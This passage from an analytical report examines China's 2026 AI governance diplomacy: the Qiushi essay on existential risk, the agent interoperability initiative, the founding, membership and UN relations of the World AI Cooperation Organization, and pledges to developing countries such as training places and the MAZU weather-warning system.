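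jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, collected reactions to the essay. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Some Chinese readers preferred a looser translation, "intelligence burst". The wording affects how fast one imagines the change, but the divergent goals and the threat to survival are in the sentence on either translation. A better reason for caution is that the essay may express the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The journal did at least stand by the passage: Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version that appeared online on 27 November, repeats it in full.

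Qing's remedies are much milder than the diagnosis. The essay does not call for slower development. Qing wanted better tools for finding risks, tracing software flaws and detecting deepfakes, along with unspecified red lines. Qing also wanted countries to build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. This is reasonable diplomacy, because rivalry between the major powers makes it hard to agree on military AI or joint risk assessment. But Qing also complained that international negotiations take years while the technology changes constantly, and starting with the easy subjects would postpone the subject that Qing treated as a possible threat to survival.

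China and the United States did discuss a harder subject that week. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump said on 20 November that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that people should remain involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's brief summary adds little, as jacquesthibs noted.

### Chinese rules and the promised legislation

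Schaefer expected Xi's call for laws to affect China as well, through more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, saw regulation already moving from broad principles to operational rules based on risk, citing three new measures in July. These covered AI ethics, agents and anthropomorphic AI, meaning systems that imitate a human personality.

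On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news outlet ifeng reported. A life cycle, taken literally, starts with training, so the standards could cover the underlying models as well as the products built on them. That would be a real change from the emphasis on applications that Lu described. The plan is not yet law, and the important details are whether developers must test frontier models before release and whether a regulator can refuse permission to release them.

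### The initiative on AI agents

On the day of Xi's speech, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, proposed an international initiative on AI agents at the conference. Yicai's *《智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议》发布* (2026) gives its ten points in full. They are mostly about making agents from different companies and countries work together. An agent built by one firm may be unable to identify another firm's agent or exchange instructions with it. The regulator wants common ways of identifying agents, compatible interfaces and protocols, and shared infrastructure to connect them. Developing countries would get tools, training and funding.

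Xinhua's *《智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议》发布* (2026) gives less space to governance, with one of its ten headings chiefly about safety. Under that heading, the regulator called for responsible release and use, respect for "the red line of human dignity", and a safety framework covering an agent's whole life. Under other points, it asked countries to respect differences in data protection and to help children, older people, people with disabilities and low-skilled groups learn to use AI.

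The first point is difficult to reconcile with the rest of China's message. The regulator hopes to move groups of agents from "controllable interaction" toward "autonomous collaboration", while the chair's statement, issued at the same conference, demands limits on what agents may do and a record of their actions. Engineers could in principle build networks of agents that act independently within strict limits. But as agents from different countries exchange more instructions, it becomes harder to establish which one caused a failure and whose law applies. A common identification system would help establish which agent caused the failure.

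Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, heard participants at the conference's smaller forums discuss similar questions: whether agents should have legal status and liability, and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal. The initiative does not settle these questions. It is a non-binding invitation to cooperate, as the digital policy project CADE pointed out in *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*.

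In the spring, the regulator and two other government bodies had already issued domestic guidelines to both regulate and promote AI agents (Yang, 2026, *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents*). The international proposal fits that approach. If other countries adopted standards based on the proposal, Chinese companies would find it easier to sell agents abroad.

### The complaint about national security

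Xi ended the second observation by asking countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but his complaint, like the similar one in the 2023 Initiative, is plainly aimed at the United States and the allies that have joined its technology restrictions. Qing was more specific, accusing unnamed states of imposing round after round of unilateral export controls, splitting the global supply chain and forming exclusive clubs outside the UN.

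China has a reasonable argument here. Export controls also affect countries that have no part in the rivalry, by raising the price of computing or limiting whom they can buy it from. A government may call a commercial advantage a security need, and outsiders often cannot check. But powerful AI has military and criminal uses, as China acknowledged in the chair's statement when it warned of threats to power grids and banks. Protecting these is an ordinary part of national security. The two governments therefore disagree about when concern about security becomes excessive, and Xi offered no test for deciding.

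China's own conduct weakens the complaint somewhat. The DigiChina forum's editors described "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures" between the two countries, and Arcesati mentioned media reports that China might restrict foreign access to some of its open-source models. If China did so for security reasons, the United States could use Xi's phrase to criticize China.

Neither the chair's statement nor the accounts of Fu's briefing include the complaint. The nearest equivalent is a milder request in the twelfth point for stable supply chains and fair competition among companies from all countries. The hosts may have left out the complaint because some governments at the meeting also have close ties with Washington.

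### Diversity and equality

In the third observation, Xi asked that AI not damage the diversity of civilizations or the distinctiveness of national cultures. Xi also wanted "humanity's common values" to shape the values of AI. The fifteenth point of the chair's statement is more practical and calls for adapting AI to different cultural settings. For a small country, that could mean a model that handles the country's language well and draws on the country's own sources for its history.

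The two requests can conflict. A government might claim that its culture requires a chatbot to avoid criticizing the leadership, and a critic might reply that free speech is a common value. Xi did not say who should decide. The regulator's agent initiative is closer to the government's position, since it calls for respect for each country's model of governance and value choices.

China connects diversity with equality. Qing cited World Bank figures that put a few developed countries' share at 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the sector's venture capital. Countries that lack computing power and data in their own languages cannot build such models, so they have little influence when others write the rules. Xi warned in the speech that this could create a "new historical injustice". The figures are a fair argument for helping poor countries, but they describe China's own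 position poorly. Thorbecke cited a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China alone.

Johanna Costigan, editor-at-large at DigiChina, took the appeal of this message seriously. Costigan wrote that Washington may dismiss it, but most of the world lives in countries without a frontier AI laboratory, and leaders there have reason to fear exclusion. Costigan pointed to a line about providing scientific public goods to the Global South in the cooperation plan that the planning agency and other departments released on 17 July. The plan has measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open source, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

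Costigan doubted that China would keep its promises when they became politically difficult. As its economic power grows, its claim to belong to the developing world is harder to believe. Costigan's test case was Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, its ethnic minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models and data. Xi's words on cultural diversity imply that China should welcome the project, but Costigan found that hard to imagine.

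China would probably answer that Xi was talking about the cultures of different countries, and that it regards Taiwan as part of China. That answer is consistent, but China would be conceding Costigan's point, because Beijing's political position would then determine which cultures the promise protects. Taiwan is an extreme case, but a government in Africa or Southeast Asia with no territorial dispute with China could get useful help with a local-language model, and might reasonably care more about that than about Taiwan.

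### Better global governance

The fourth observation is a request to coordinate. Xi wanted countries to bring their AI development strategies, rules and technical standards closer together, form a consensus-based global framework soon, and help the Global South build capacity. In the chair's statement, China added that governments should consider international trade rules for AI and make it easier to recognize each other's standards.

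Under mutual recognition, two countries would accept each other's safety tests, so a company could test a product once and sell it in both. A small state would save the cost of a testing laboratory, but it would have to trust a foreign one. Chinese exporters would gain easier access to markets, and so would American and European exporters if their governments took part.

Yao Xu, secretary-general of a center for AI governance at Fudan University, gave the most favorable reading. Yao argued in an article for Xinhua that the 15 points together build a new framework for governing AI worldwide, according to the summary in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026). The points cover more than Xi's speech, especially on energy, jobs and agents. But a framework needs governments that have agreed to follow it,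 and no government has signed these points.

Xi's hope for a framework "at an early date" is also hard to reconcile with Qing, who expected no comprehensive agreement in the short term and warned against forcing a single regulatory model on everyone. Qing's expectation is more realistic, because governments that cannot yet agree on how to audit an algorithm are unlikely to agree soon on a common system for all of AI.

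## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The WAICO agreement is a treaty, so it will legally bind the governments that ratify it, unlike the chair's statement. An organization with a headquarters and a permanent staff could also keep working on common standards for years after the Shanghai conference. By November 2026 Chinese officials counted 38 founding members. China had ratified the agreement and Russia's government had accepted it, but the organization was not yet operating.

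### From proposal to secretariat

After the signing in July, each government had to obtain any approval its constitution requires and notify the depositary, the government or office that keeps the original treaty and counts the consents. WAICO will legally exist only when the agreement enters into force. Its members can then hold a first official meeting, choose a head, adopt a budget and hire a permanent secretariat.

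| Step | WAICO's progress |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Li Qiang, 26 July 2025 |
| Signature | 29 countries on 16 July 2026; 38 founding members by 3 November |
| Ratification or acceptance | China's legislature voted on 6 November; Russia published its decree on 18 November |
| Entry into force | Still ahead in early November |
| Secretariat | China is preparing it |

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which handles most of the legislature's business between its yearly full sessions, ratified the agreement for China on 6 November. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement on establishing World AI* (2026) reports that the committee also passed a law on cross-border corruption and a revised Water Law at the same meeting. Xinhua published the full text of the decision, a single sentence approving the agreement that China's representative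 had signed in Shanghai.

Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China, as initiator and host, had been the first country to ratify, and that this proved its commitment, according to Xinhua. Ratifying was also the minimum China could do, since other governments would have had little reason to hurry the treaty through their parliaments before the host had ratified it.

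Russia followed within two weeks. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement, which the government published on 18 November. The Chinese headline of Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) uses a word that can mean "ratified", but the decree it quotes uses "accept". Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, acceptance binds a state as firmly as ratification, but governments often use acceptance for agreements they can join without a vote in parliament.

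Mishustin's decree also instructed Russia's foreign ministry to complete the last step by notifying China's government, which suggests that China is the depositary. This is a clerical role that the UN Secretary-General fills for many worldwide treaties. It gives China no authority over other members, but it means that news of further ratifications will probably come from Beijing first.

How soon WAICO can start work depends on how many ratifications its agreement requires, which is not in the official announcements. The process can be quick, as it was for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Beijing-based development bank that China also initiated. Fifty countries signed the bank's founding agreement in June 2015. The agreement required at least ten ratifications, from countries that together held at least half of the initial capital, and it entered into force that December. The bank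 opened in January 2016. If WAICO's threshold is similarly low, it could legally exist in early 2027. Reaching a threshold of twenty could take much longer, since some signatories, such as Brazil, need their legislatures to approve treaties.

On 3 November an official of China's state planning agency said that China was working to make WAICO operational, according to IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026). The official's Chinese expression, which Guo also used six days later, roughly means turning a body that exists on paper into one with its own premises and staff. Guo added that the work would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Neither official gave an opening date or named a head.

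### What the agreement contains

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the fullest official description of the treaty, in one paragraph. The ministry describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" based in Shanghai. It says the organization follows the purposes of the UN Charter, takes a people-centered approach, and works by "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a formula that Chinese diplomats also use for the Belt and Road program. WAICO aims to promote international cooperation on AI and global AI governance, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

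Fu's list in New York was mostly about providing help, but according to the ministry, the founding treaty also gives WAICO a purpose in global AI governance. A future secretariat could cite that wording if it wanted to draft model rules or safety guidelines.

The day after the signing, RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) described WAICO in more practical terms, giving its objectives as wider international cooperation, better access to AI technologies and services, and the promotion of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. The RCC is a regional body for cooperation on communications among mostly post-Soviet countries, six of which had just signed. Sputnik listed the same objectives in November in almost the same words, so both probably drew on the treaty or an official summary of it.

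The RCC also lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems interoperable, and supporting open source. Two systems are interoperable if they can exchange data and instructions without special adaptation. The Chinese internet regulator's proposal for common ways to identify and connect AI agents would fit this work well, although the regulator published it separately from WAICO.

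The RCC's list is more technical than anything Fu reportedly told diplomats in New York, and China's foreign ministry omitted it from its own summary. If the list is accurate, WAICO will do more than run training courses. Standards influence which products work with a country's existing systems and how much it costs to switch suppliers later. Neither the RCC nor the ministry mentions any power to inspect laboratories, test models before release or penalize governments, so WAICO should not be described as a regulator.

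The announcements also do not describe the organization's organs, voting system or funding, which would show who runs it. International organizations commonly have an assembly of all members, a smaller council that meets more often, and a secretariat that does the daily work. Control of the organization would depend partly on whether some countries had permanent seats on such a council or all seats rotated.

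Voting rules could matter even more. If each member has one vote, China has the same formal weight as Dominica, a Caribbean island state with fewer than 100,000 people. If WAICO decides by consensus, any member can block a proposal. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank weights votes largely by capital, which has given China about a quarter of the votes and an effective veto over the bank's most important decisions. WAICO isn't a bank, so it has less reason to tie votes to money, but the "joint contribution" formula doesn't rule that out.

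WAICO's members may pay fixed dues, or China, as host, may cover most of the costs. Many of the signatories are poor and would prefer the second arrangement. It would also give China considerable influence over staffing and programs, even if the treaty gave it no special rights, because the secretariat's salaries would depend largely on Chinese money. The training and equipment that Xi promised in Shanghai do not show which arrangement WAICO will use. Lin Jian presented them on 17 July as things that China would provide, and did not describe them as part of a WAICO budget (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

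Outsiders should eventually be able to check all this through two official channels. Chinese law requires the legislature's gazette to publish treaties that the Standing Committee has ratified. Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, member states must also register treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. Registration normally follows entry into force, so it is unlikely to help a government deciding now whether to join.

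### The signatories

Chinese officials said 29 countries signed on the first day but named only a few. The foreign ministry listed Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia alongside China. The RCC adds Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which relied on Reuters, adds Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, bringing the number of named countries to 14.

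According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, the founders were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries. That adds up to 28, one fewer than the 29 in the title, so the 12 Asian countries presumably don't include China.

The seven governments that followed Dominica on 31 July were Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

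| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, including China | 13 countries | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | 10 countries | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica | 4 |
| Unidentified | | | 1 |
| All | 29 | 8 | 38 |

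The planning agency and Guo both gave a figure of 38 countries in November, but the July announcements account for only 37. The other country most likely signed between 1 August and 3 November. Its identity would matter mainly if it were in a region where WAICO has few members, such as Western Europe, and China would then have had good reason to publicize it.

Guo called all 38 countries founding members, including those that did not sign at the ceremony. Founders sometimes get privileges, such as a say in an organization's first rules. An open list of founders lets China offer the same status to governments that were still hesitating in July.

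WAICO's 38 countries make up about a fifth of the UN's membership. They include Brazil and Indonesia, two of the largest developing democracies, so the organization extends beyond China's political allies. The African group is also sizable, though it includes only about a quarter of the continent's states.

Based on the regional count, the United States, Canada, Britain and every member of the European Union were absent from the July lists. The count is less conclusive for Asia, where five of the first signatories are unnamed. But if India, Japan or South Korea had been among them, Chinese state media would very likely have named them, since it named Laos.

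China is the only known WAICO member whose companies build AI models close to the frontier. If WAICO matches suppliers with countries that want AI, as Ma Zhaoxu proposed, China would be the main supplier unless the organization also works with companies from outside its membership. The membership also limits what WAICO can do about safety. Even if members agreed on sound rules for testing frontier models, those rules would not apply to the American laboratories that build many of the most capable ones.

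The choice of signatories gives some idea of how governments see the organization. Kazakhstan sent its deputy prime minister for AI and digital development, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Brunei's signatory handles transport and communications, and Togo's handles public service efficiency and digital transformation. Esther Dweck, minister of management and innovation in public services, represented Brazil, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Foreign ministers signed for Laos and Pakistan, but most of the others named here run economic or digital ministries. They are likely to judge WAICO by whether it helps them digitize a tax office or train civil servants.

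Accounts differ on who represented Russia. China's foreign ministry listed Maxim Oreshkin, deputy chief of staff to President Vladimir Putin, while Российская газета's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) reported that the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, signed. Perhaps both attended. Five of the eight later signatories, including Iran and Georgia, signed through their ambassadors in Beijing, and Vietnam signed through its chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy in the ambassador's absence. These signatures count as much as a minister's, although sending a diplomat already in Beijing takes less effort.

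### Reasons for joining or waiting

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, gave the most ambitious public endorsement. Xinhua reported that he said at the opening of the conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of AI. Kazakhstan has made AI a government priority and has a minister for it. A middle-sized country can also make itself heard more easily in an organization that doesn't include the United States or the large European states.

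Russian accounts give different motives. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, wrote that the organization should prevent digital inequality, which the race to develop AI could make worse. According to Vesti, foreign ministry spokesperson Maria Zakharova had earlier described AI as an additional area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing. Cooperation with Beijing is probably closer to Russia's main interest. Western sanctions have for years restricted Russia's access to advanced technology, as they have Iran's and Cuba's in different ways. All three countries have reason to welcome a forum in which China is the chief supplier.

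The RCC offered a reason that would suit more countries, describing WAICO as a step toward balanced rules that account for states still building their digital capacity as well as technologically advanced ones. This is a fair expectation if members write the rules together. But small states seldom have the specialists to draft technical standards, so they usually adopt a text that someone else has prepared, and China would be best placed to prepare it in WAICO.

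Joining also requires little at first, because the duties begin only after ratification. Signing brings good relations with the host and perhaps priority when training or equipment is handed out. Several signatories evidently do not see joining as choosing a side. Brazil and Serbia had already joined the Global Partnership on AI, which Western democracies dominated. Georgia had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in 2024, at the same ceremony as the United States and the European Union.

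Governments that have not signed also lose little by waiting, since Guo repeated in November that China welcomed more members. A cautious finance ministry would want to see the scale of dues before committing, and a foreign ministry would want to know the voting rules. Countries that depend on American chips or security guarantees have another reason to wait. The list of signatories therefore doesn't show which governments oppose WAICO or which support China's whole approach to AI.

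### The claim to be the first

Xinhua called WAICO the world's first intergovernmental organization for dealing with the opportunities and challenges of AI, and credited "mankind" with its creation in the headline. The obvious rival for that title is the Global Partnership on AI, which fourteen countries and the European Union launched in June 2020. The founding countries included the United States, Britain, France, Japan and India, and membership later grew to 29. Its expert working groups studied subjects such as responsible AI, data governance and the future of work. In 2024 the partnership merged its activities with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of mostly rich countries.

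The Global Partnership was intergovernmental, devoted to AI, and six years older than WAICO, but it had no founding treaty. Its members joined by political agreement, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. WAICO is designed as an independent organization that members join by legal consent, which usually lets such a body sign contracts, employ staff and conclude agreements in its own name.

The Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, is a treaty on AI whose parties accept duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The parties meet to review how the treaty is working, but they did not create a separate AI organization.

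Xinhua's claim is defensible if "organization" has its strict legal meaning, but much weaker if it implies that governments had never before set up a joint body on AI. The headline's use of "global" is also loose, since neither WAICO nor the Global Partnership came near to including every country. The Global Partnership included the European Union and several Asian powers, while WAICO has more African and Central Asian members. When the headline appeared on 17 July, countries had signed the WAICO agreement but none had ratified it.

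### Complement or competitor to the UN

China made its most direct case that WAICO supports the UN when Foreign Minister Wang Yi met António Guterres in Shanghai on 17 July. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), Wang said WAICO's purposes were to advance AI that puts people first and benefits humanity, help the Global South keep pace and avoid a new AI divide, and further support the UN "in playing its primary role" on AI.

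Wang did not list Ma's goal of aligning national rules and standards. This suited the listener, because common rules are the part of WAICO's work most likely to overlap with the UN's.

China still wanted to align AI rules with others, however. On the same day, a reporter from The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, asked Lin Jian how WAICO relates to the UN's work on governing AI. Lin replied that China was committed to advancing governance "under the UN framework", citing the General Assembly resolution on capacity-building that China had promoted and China's support for the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. In the same answer, Lin said that China would work with others to improve alignment on "AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards".

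Lin's answer showed that China takes part in the UN's work, which few people doubt, but Lin did not explain how WAICO and the UN would divide the work. Lin did not name any subject that WAICO would leave to the UN or any procedure for settling overlaps.

The treaty, as the foreign ministry describes it, includes no legal connection to the UN. An organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter accepts broad aims, such as peace and international cooperation, but does not have to report to the UN or follow its decisions as a result. Governments can create a closer legal connection. Under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter, an independent organization can become a specialized agency by signing an agreement with the UN, as the World Health Organization did. Under looser arrangements, two secretariats exchange information and run projects together. Wang offered Guterres stronger coordination,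 but according to the ministry's account they did not announce an agreement of either kind.

According to the Chinese account, Guterres replied by praising the initiative to establish WAICO and saying that the UN was ready to support it in playing an important role. He also fully endorsed the main propositions in Xi's speech, in particular the emphasis on AI for good, inclusiveness and security. This is useful evidence that the head of the UN did not treat WAICO as a threat, but it comes from his hosts, and he was unlikely to object to their new organization during a courtesy call. In a more general speech the same day, Xinhua reported, Guterres said that a "handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. WAICO includes more than a handful of countries, but most of the world is still outside it.

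The best argument that WAICO complements the UN is that developing countries need far more practical help than the UN has provided. If WAICO trains engineers in Togo or helps Laos build a Lao-language dataset, that doesn't detract from UN discussions in New York or Geneva. A smaller group can also start sooner than 193 governments, many of which disagree about AI. Many organizations outside the UN, including regional development banks, already work alongside it with little conflict.

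Competition is more likely over standards. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in Geneva, already develops technical standards for communications and some uses of AI. If the RCC is right that harmonizing standards is one of WAICO's main functions, the two will work on some of the same subjects. WAICO would reinforce the UN if it promoted standards that governments have already adopted in Geneva. If it wrote its own and its members required them in public purchasing, companies and governments would have to choose between two sets. WAICO's membership makes this more awkward, because most of the countries whose companies compete with China's would have no vote on its standards.

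Attention is also scarce. A small country may have only two or three officials who follow AI policy, and each new organization brings meetings, questionnaires and drafts to read. Those officials will tend to go where money or equipment is available. A forum can therefore lose importance without anyone opposing it, because governments send their experts elsewhere. Gill's remark in New York that the UN should remain the home of AI governance makes sense as a precaution against this.

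Another possibility is that WAICO will matter most within the UN. Its 38 members could agree on a position in Shanghai and then defend it together in the General Assembly. A fifth of the UN's membership would not control the outcome, but it would be a good start toward a majority. China would then be strengthening both the UN as a forum and its own position there, and Wang's third purpose would be equally sincere and self-interested. This would require the signatories to vote together consistently, which they may not do. Brazil, Iran and Vietnam have quite different foreign policies, and joining a technology organization does not oblige any of them to vote with China.

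Whether WAICO signs a cooperation agreement with the UN will probably be the clearest evidence of China's intentions. WAICO can't sign one until it legally exists, and by then Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026, will almost certainly have left office. His successor will then have to decide how much of the support Guterres expressed in Shanghai to put into writing.

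## What China offered developing countries

In his opening speech in Shanghai, Xi made three promises for the next five years. China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs, develop AI application centers with six international groupings, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system. These offers did not depend on WAICO, which had yet to start work. Only MAZU has a clear record of delivery so far. None of the promises covers compute, which Jeres of Zambia had called the binding constraint for most of Africa.

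### 5,000 training places

Five thousand places over five years comes to 1,000 a year. The Group of 77, the main caucus of developing countries at the UN, usually lists 134 members, including China. If China shared the places equally among them, each country would get seven or eight a year, or about 37 over the five years. Eight trained officials a year would make a real difference to Dominica but very little to Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people.

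Xi did not say which ministry would run the courses, who could apply or how long they would last. The length matters because one place could mean a two-week seminar, which can teach an official what to ask a supplier before signing a contract, or the months of practice an engineer needs to adapt a model to a local language.

China had already run programs like these. In September 2024 it promised developing countries ten AI workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. Its weather agency also trained nearly 1,000 people from more than 100 developing countries and regions in early-warning technology between 2024 and the summer of 2026, according to China Daily. That is roughly 400 a year in one specialty. If China counts weather courses toward the 5,000, this existing program could supply about 2,000 of the places without growing.

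The 5,000 places would benefit more people if China gave many of them to teachers. A lecturer who returns from Shanghai with a usable course can teach it to several hundred students. At a forum during the Shanghai conference, Khaled Ghedira of the African Scientific, Research and Innovation Council described a network of about 40 African institutions that had trained teachers from 11 countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). It is unclear how many of the places China had filled by early December, or with whom.

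### Centers with six groupings

The second promise was to develop "international AI application cooperation centers" with these partners:

- the African Union
- the Arab League
- ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries
- CELAC, which brings together the countries of Latin America and the Caribbean
- the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that includes Russia, India, Pakistan and most of Central Asia
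- BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa

The six groups together cover most of the developing world, though unevenly. Egypt belongs to the Arab League, the African Union and BRICS, so it could approach three centers. The Solomon Islands and Papua New Guinea belong to none of the six, although both already use MAZU in some form.

The word "application" suggests work on using AI in hospitals, farms or government offices, with less emphasis on basic research. Xi did not say what a center would do, where it would be or who would pay for it. It could be a building in Addis Ababa with engineers and computers, or an office in China that arranges study visits. The first would be worth far more to the African Union's 55 members.

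"Develop" could also mean expanding an existing center. China launched an AI development and cooperation center for BRICS in July 2024, so at least one of the six partners already had one two years before the speech. Judging whether China has kept this promise would require knowing what each center had in July 2026 and what China added afterwards.

### The MAZU weather-warning system

MAZU is much easier to check, because the China Meteorological Administration (CMA), the national weather agency, announces each delivery. The CMA launched the system at the 2025 Shanghai conference and named it after a sea goddess revered along China's southern coast. The letters also stand for multi-hazard, alert, zero-gap and universal. Gong (2025) reported in *China's Climate Early Warning AI System* that Shanghai's weather service and research institutions including the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed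 a version for cities, and that pilots had begun in 35 countries and regions in January 2025.

Recipients get MAZU in one of two forms. The simpler is a cloud service that gives forecasters online access to images from China's Fengyun weather satellites and two kinds of forecast. One comes from a conventional numerical model, which uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. The other comes from AI models, which have learned from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change and need far less computing for each forecast. Meteorologists in Papua New Guinea had this service in April as Tropical Cyclone Maila approached, according to China Economic Net's *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?* (2026).

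Chinese and local meteorologists adapt the fuller version of Mazu, China's AI weather warning system, to each country and build it into the weather service's daily work. Peng (2026), in *China’s AI weather warning system Mazu expanding across Global South*, counted seven countries with this version just after Xi's speech, and about 40 that had tested the cloud service. By October, eight countries had the fuller version and more than 50 had tested the cloud service, according to China Economic Net's *China's MAZU All-in-One Box Makes Global Debut at COP31 Forum* (2026).

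Djibouti is an example of the fuller version. The China Meteorological Administration (CMA) donated a city warning system in July 2025, and Djibouti put it into operation that December. In July 2026 the CMA handed over a second version, with a small terminal that takes local observations, runs forecasts and issues alerts. The CMA's *MAZU-Djibouti 2.0 delivered to the Republic of Djibouti* (2026) reports that the new version forecasts up to three days ahead, updates every six hours and uses grid points 3 kilometers apart instead of 9. The finer grid gives forecasters a better chance of telling whether a squall will hit the port or miss it.

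The engineers also had to work around the shortages that Jeres described. CCTV's *“妈祖”为何这么“棒”* (2026) explains that Djibouti's forecasters could receive satellite data but lacked the computing power and reliable networks to turn it into warnings, so the CMA built the forecasting chip into the terminal. The Belt and Road Portal describes a three-phase plan under which Djibouti will first get customized port services, then monitoring terminals around the country, and eventually warnings for its inland towns.

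The CMA has since put similar equipment into a "box" that combines storage, computing, networking and a display. It can work offline and can also use cloud services when connected to the internet. Global Times' *China’s Mazu early weather warning box makes global debut* (2026) reported that Sri Lanka received one on 1 November. Nepal got its own version on 22 September, less than a month after a cloud trial that followed a deadly mudslide on the Chinese border, according to Xinhua's *China delivers customized MAZU early warning solution to Nepal* (2026). The main accounts for the other countries are Xinhua's *“妈祖”出海，中国气象智能预警方案走向世界* (2026) and the Associated Press of Pakistan's *China to extend AI-powered meteorological early warning system to 30 countries*.

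| Country | What MAZU provides | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Djibouti | Warnings for the port, with on-site forecasting | China Meteorological Administration |
| Ethiopia | Rainstorm warnings; services for farming, river basins and aviation | Xinhua |
| Jordan | Warnings in Arabic | Associated Press of Pakistan |
| Mongolia | Snowstorm guidance in Mongolian, sent to herders' phones | CCTV |
| Nepal | A version fitted to local terrain and hazards | Xinhua |
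| Pakistan | Joint tools for glacial lake floods and monsoon rain, using Pakistan's own radar data | Associated Press of Pakistan |
| Solomon Islands | Monitoring, forecasting and warning | Xinhua |
| Sri Lanka | A box with aviation and maritime modules, due in service by the end of 2026 | Global Times |

China can probably keep this promise. The CMA needs to add fewer than five countries a year if the seven that had MAZU in July count toward the 30, or six a year if Xi meant 30 new ones. The agency reached seven countries in the system's first year, and in September it announced a plan to introduce MAZU in Central Asia in 2026 and 2027, which could add up to five more.

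The official English text makes the pledge easier to meet. It says China will "enable 30 countries to use" MAZU, and more than 30 were already trying the cloud service when Xi spoke. The Chinese wording is closer to putting the system into practical use on the ground in 30 countries. That fits the fuller version better, so the eight is the relevant count.

The system's benefits are harder to judge because nearly all the evidence comes from the Chinese weather agency and state media. CCTV reported that MAZU gave early warning of heavy rain in Pakistan this year and that the authorities moved people in time. This may well be true, but crediting MAZU with the result would require comparing its warnings with the forecasts Pakistan already had and counting its false alarms. Warnings also need to reach people who can act on them. The agency has at least worked on this problem, since CCTV reported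 that MAZU can send short satellite messages to places without network coverage.

In Shanghai, Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited MAZU as the kind of project that could bring tangible results soon, according to Fudan University. Kouam Magloire, who runs data processing at Cameroon's weather service, saw a major opportunity in a related project that China's science ministry is funding, the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reported. MAZU supports the UN's Early Warnings for All initiative, which aims to protect everyone by the end of 2027, well before Xi's five-year deadline.

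### What China promised on compute

When Jeres praised the Shanghai undertakings on computing, he most likely meant those in the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan. He can't have meant Xi's speech. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, released the plan with other departments on the day Xi spoke.

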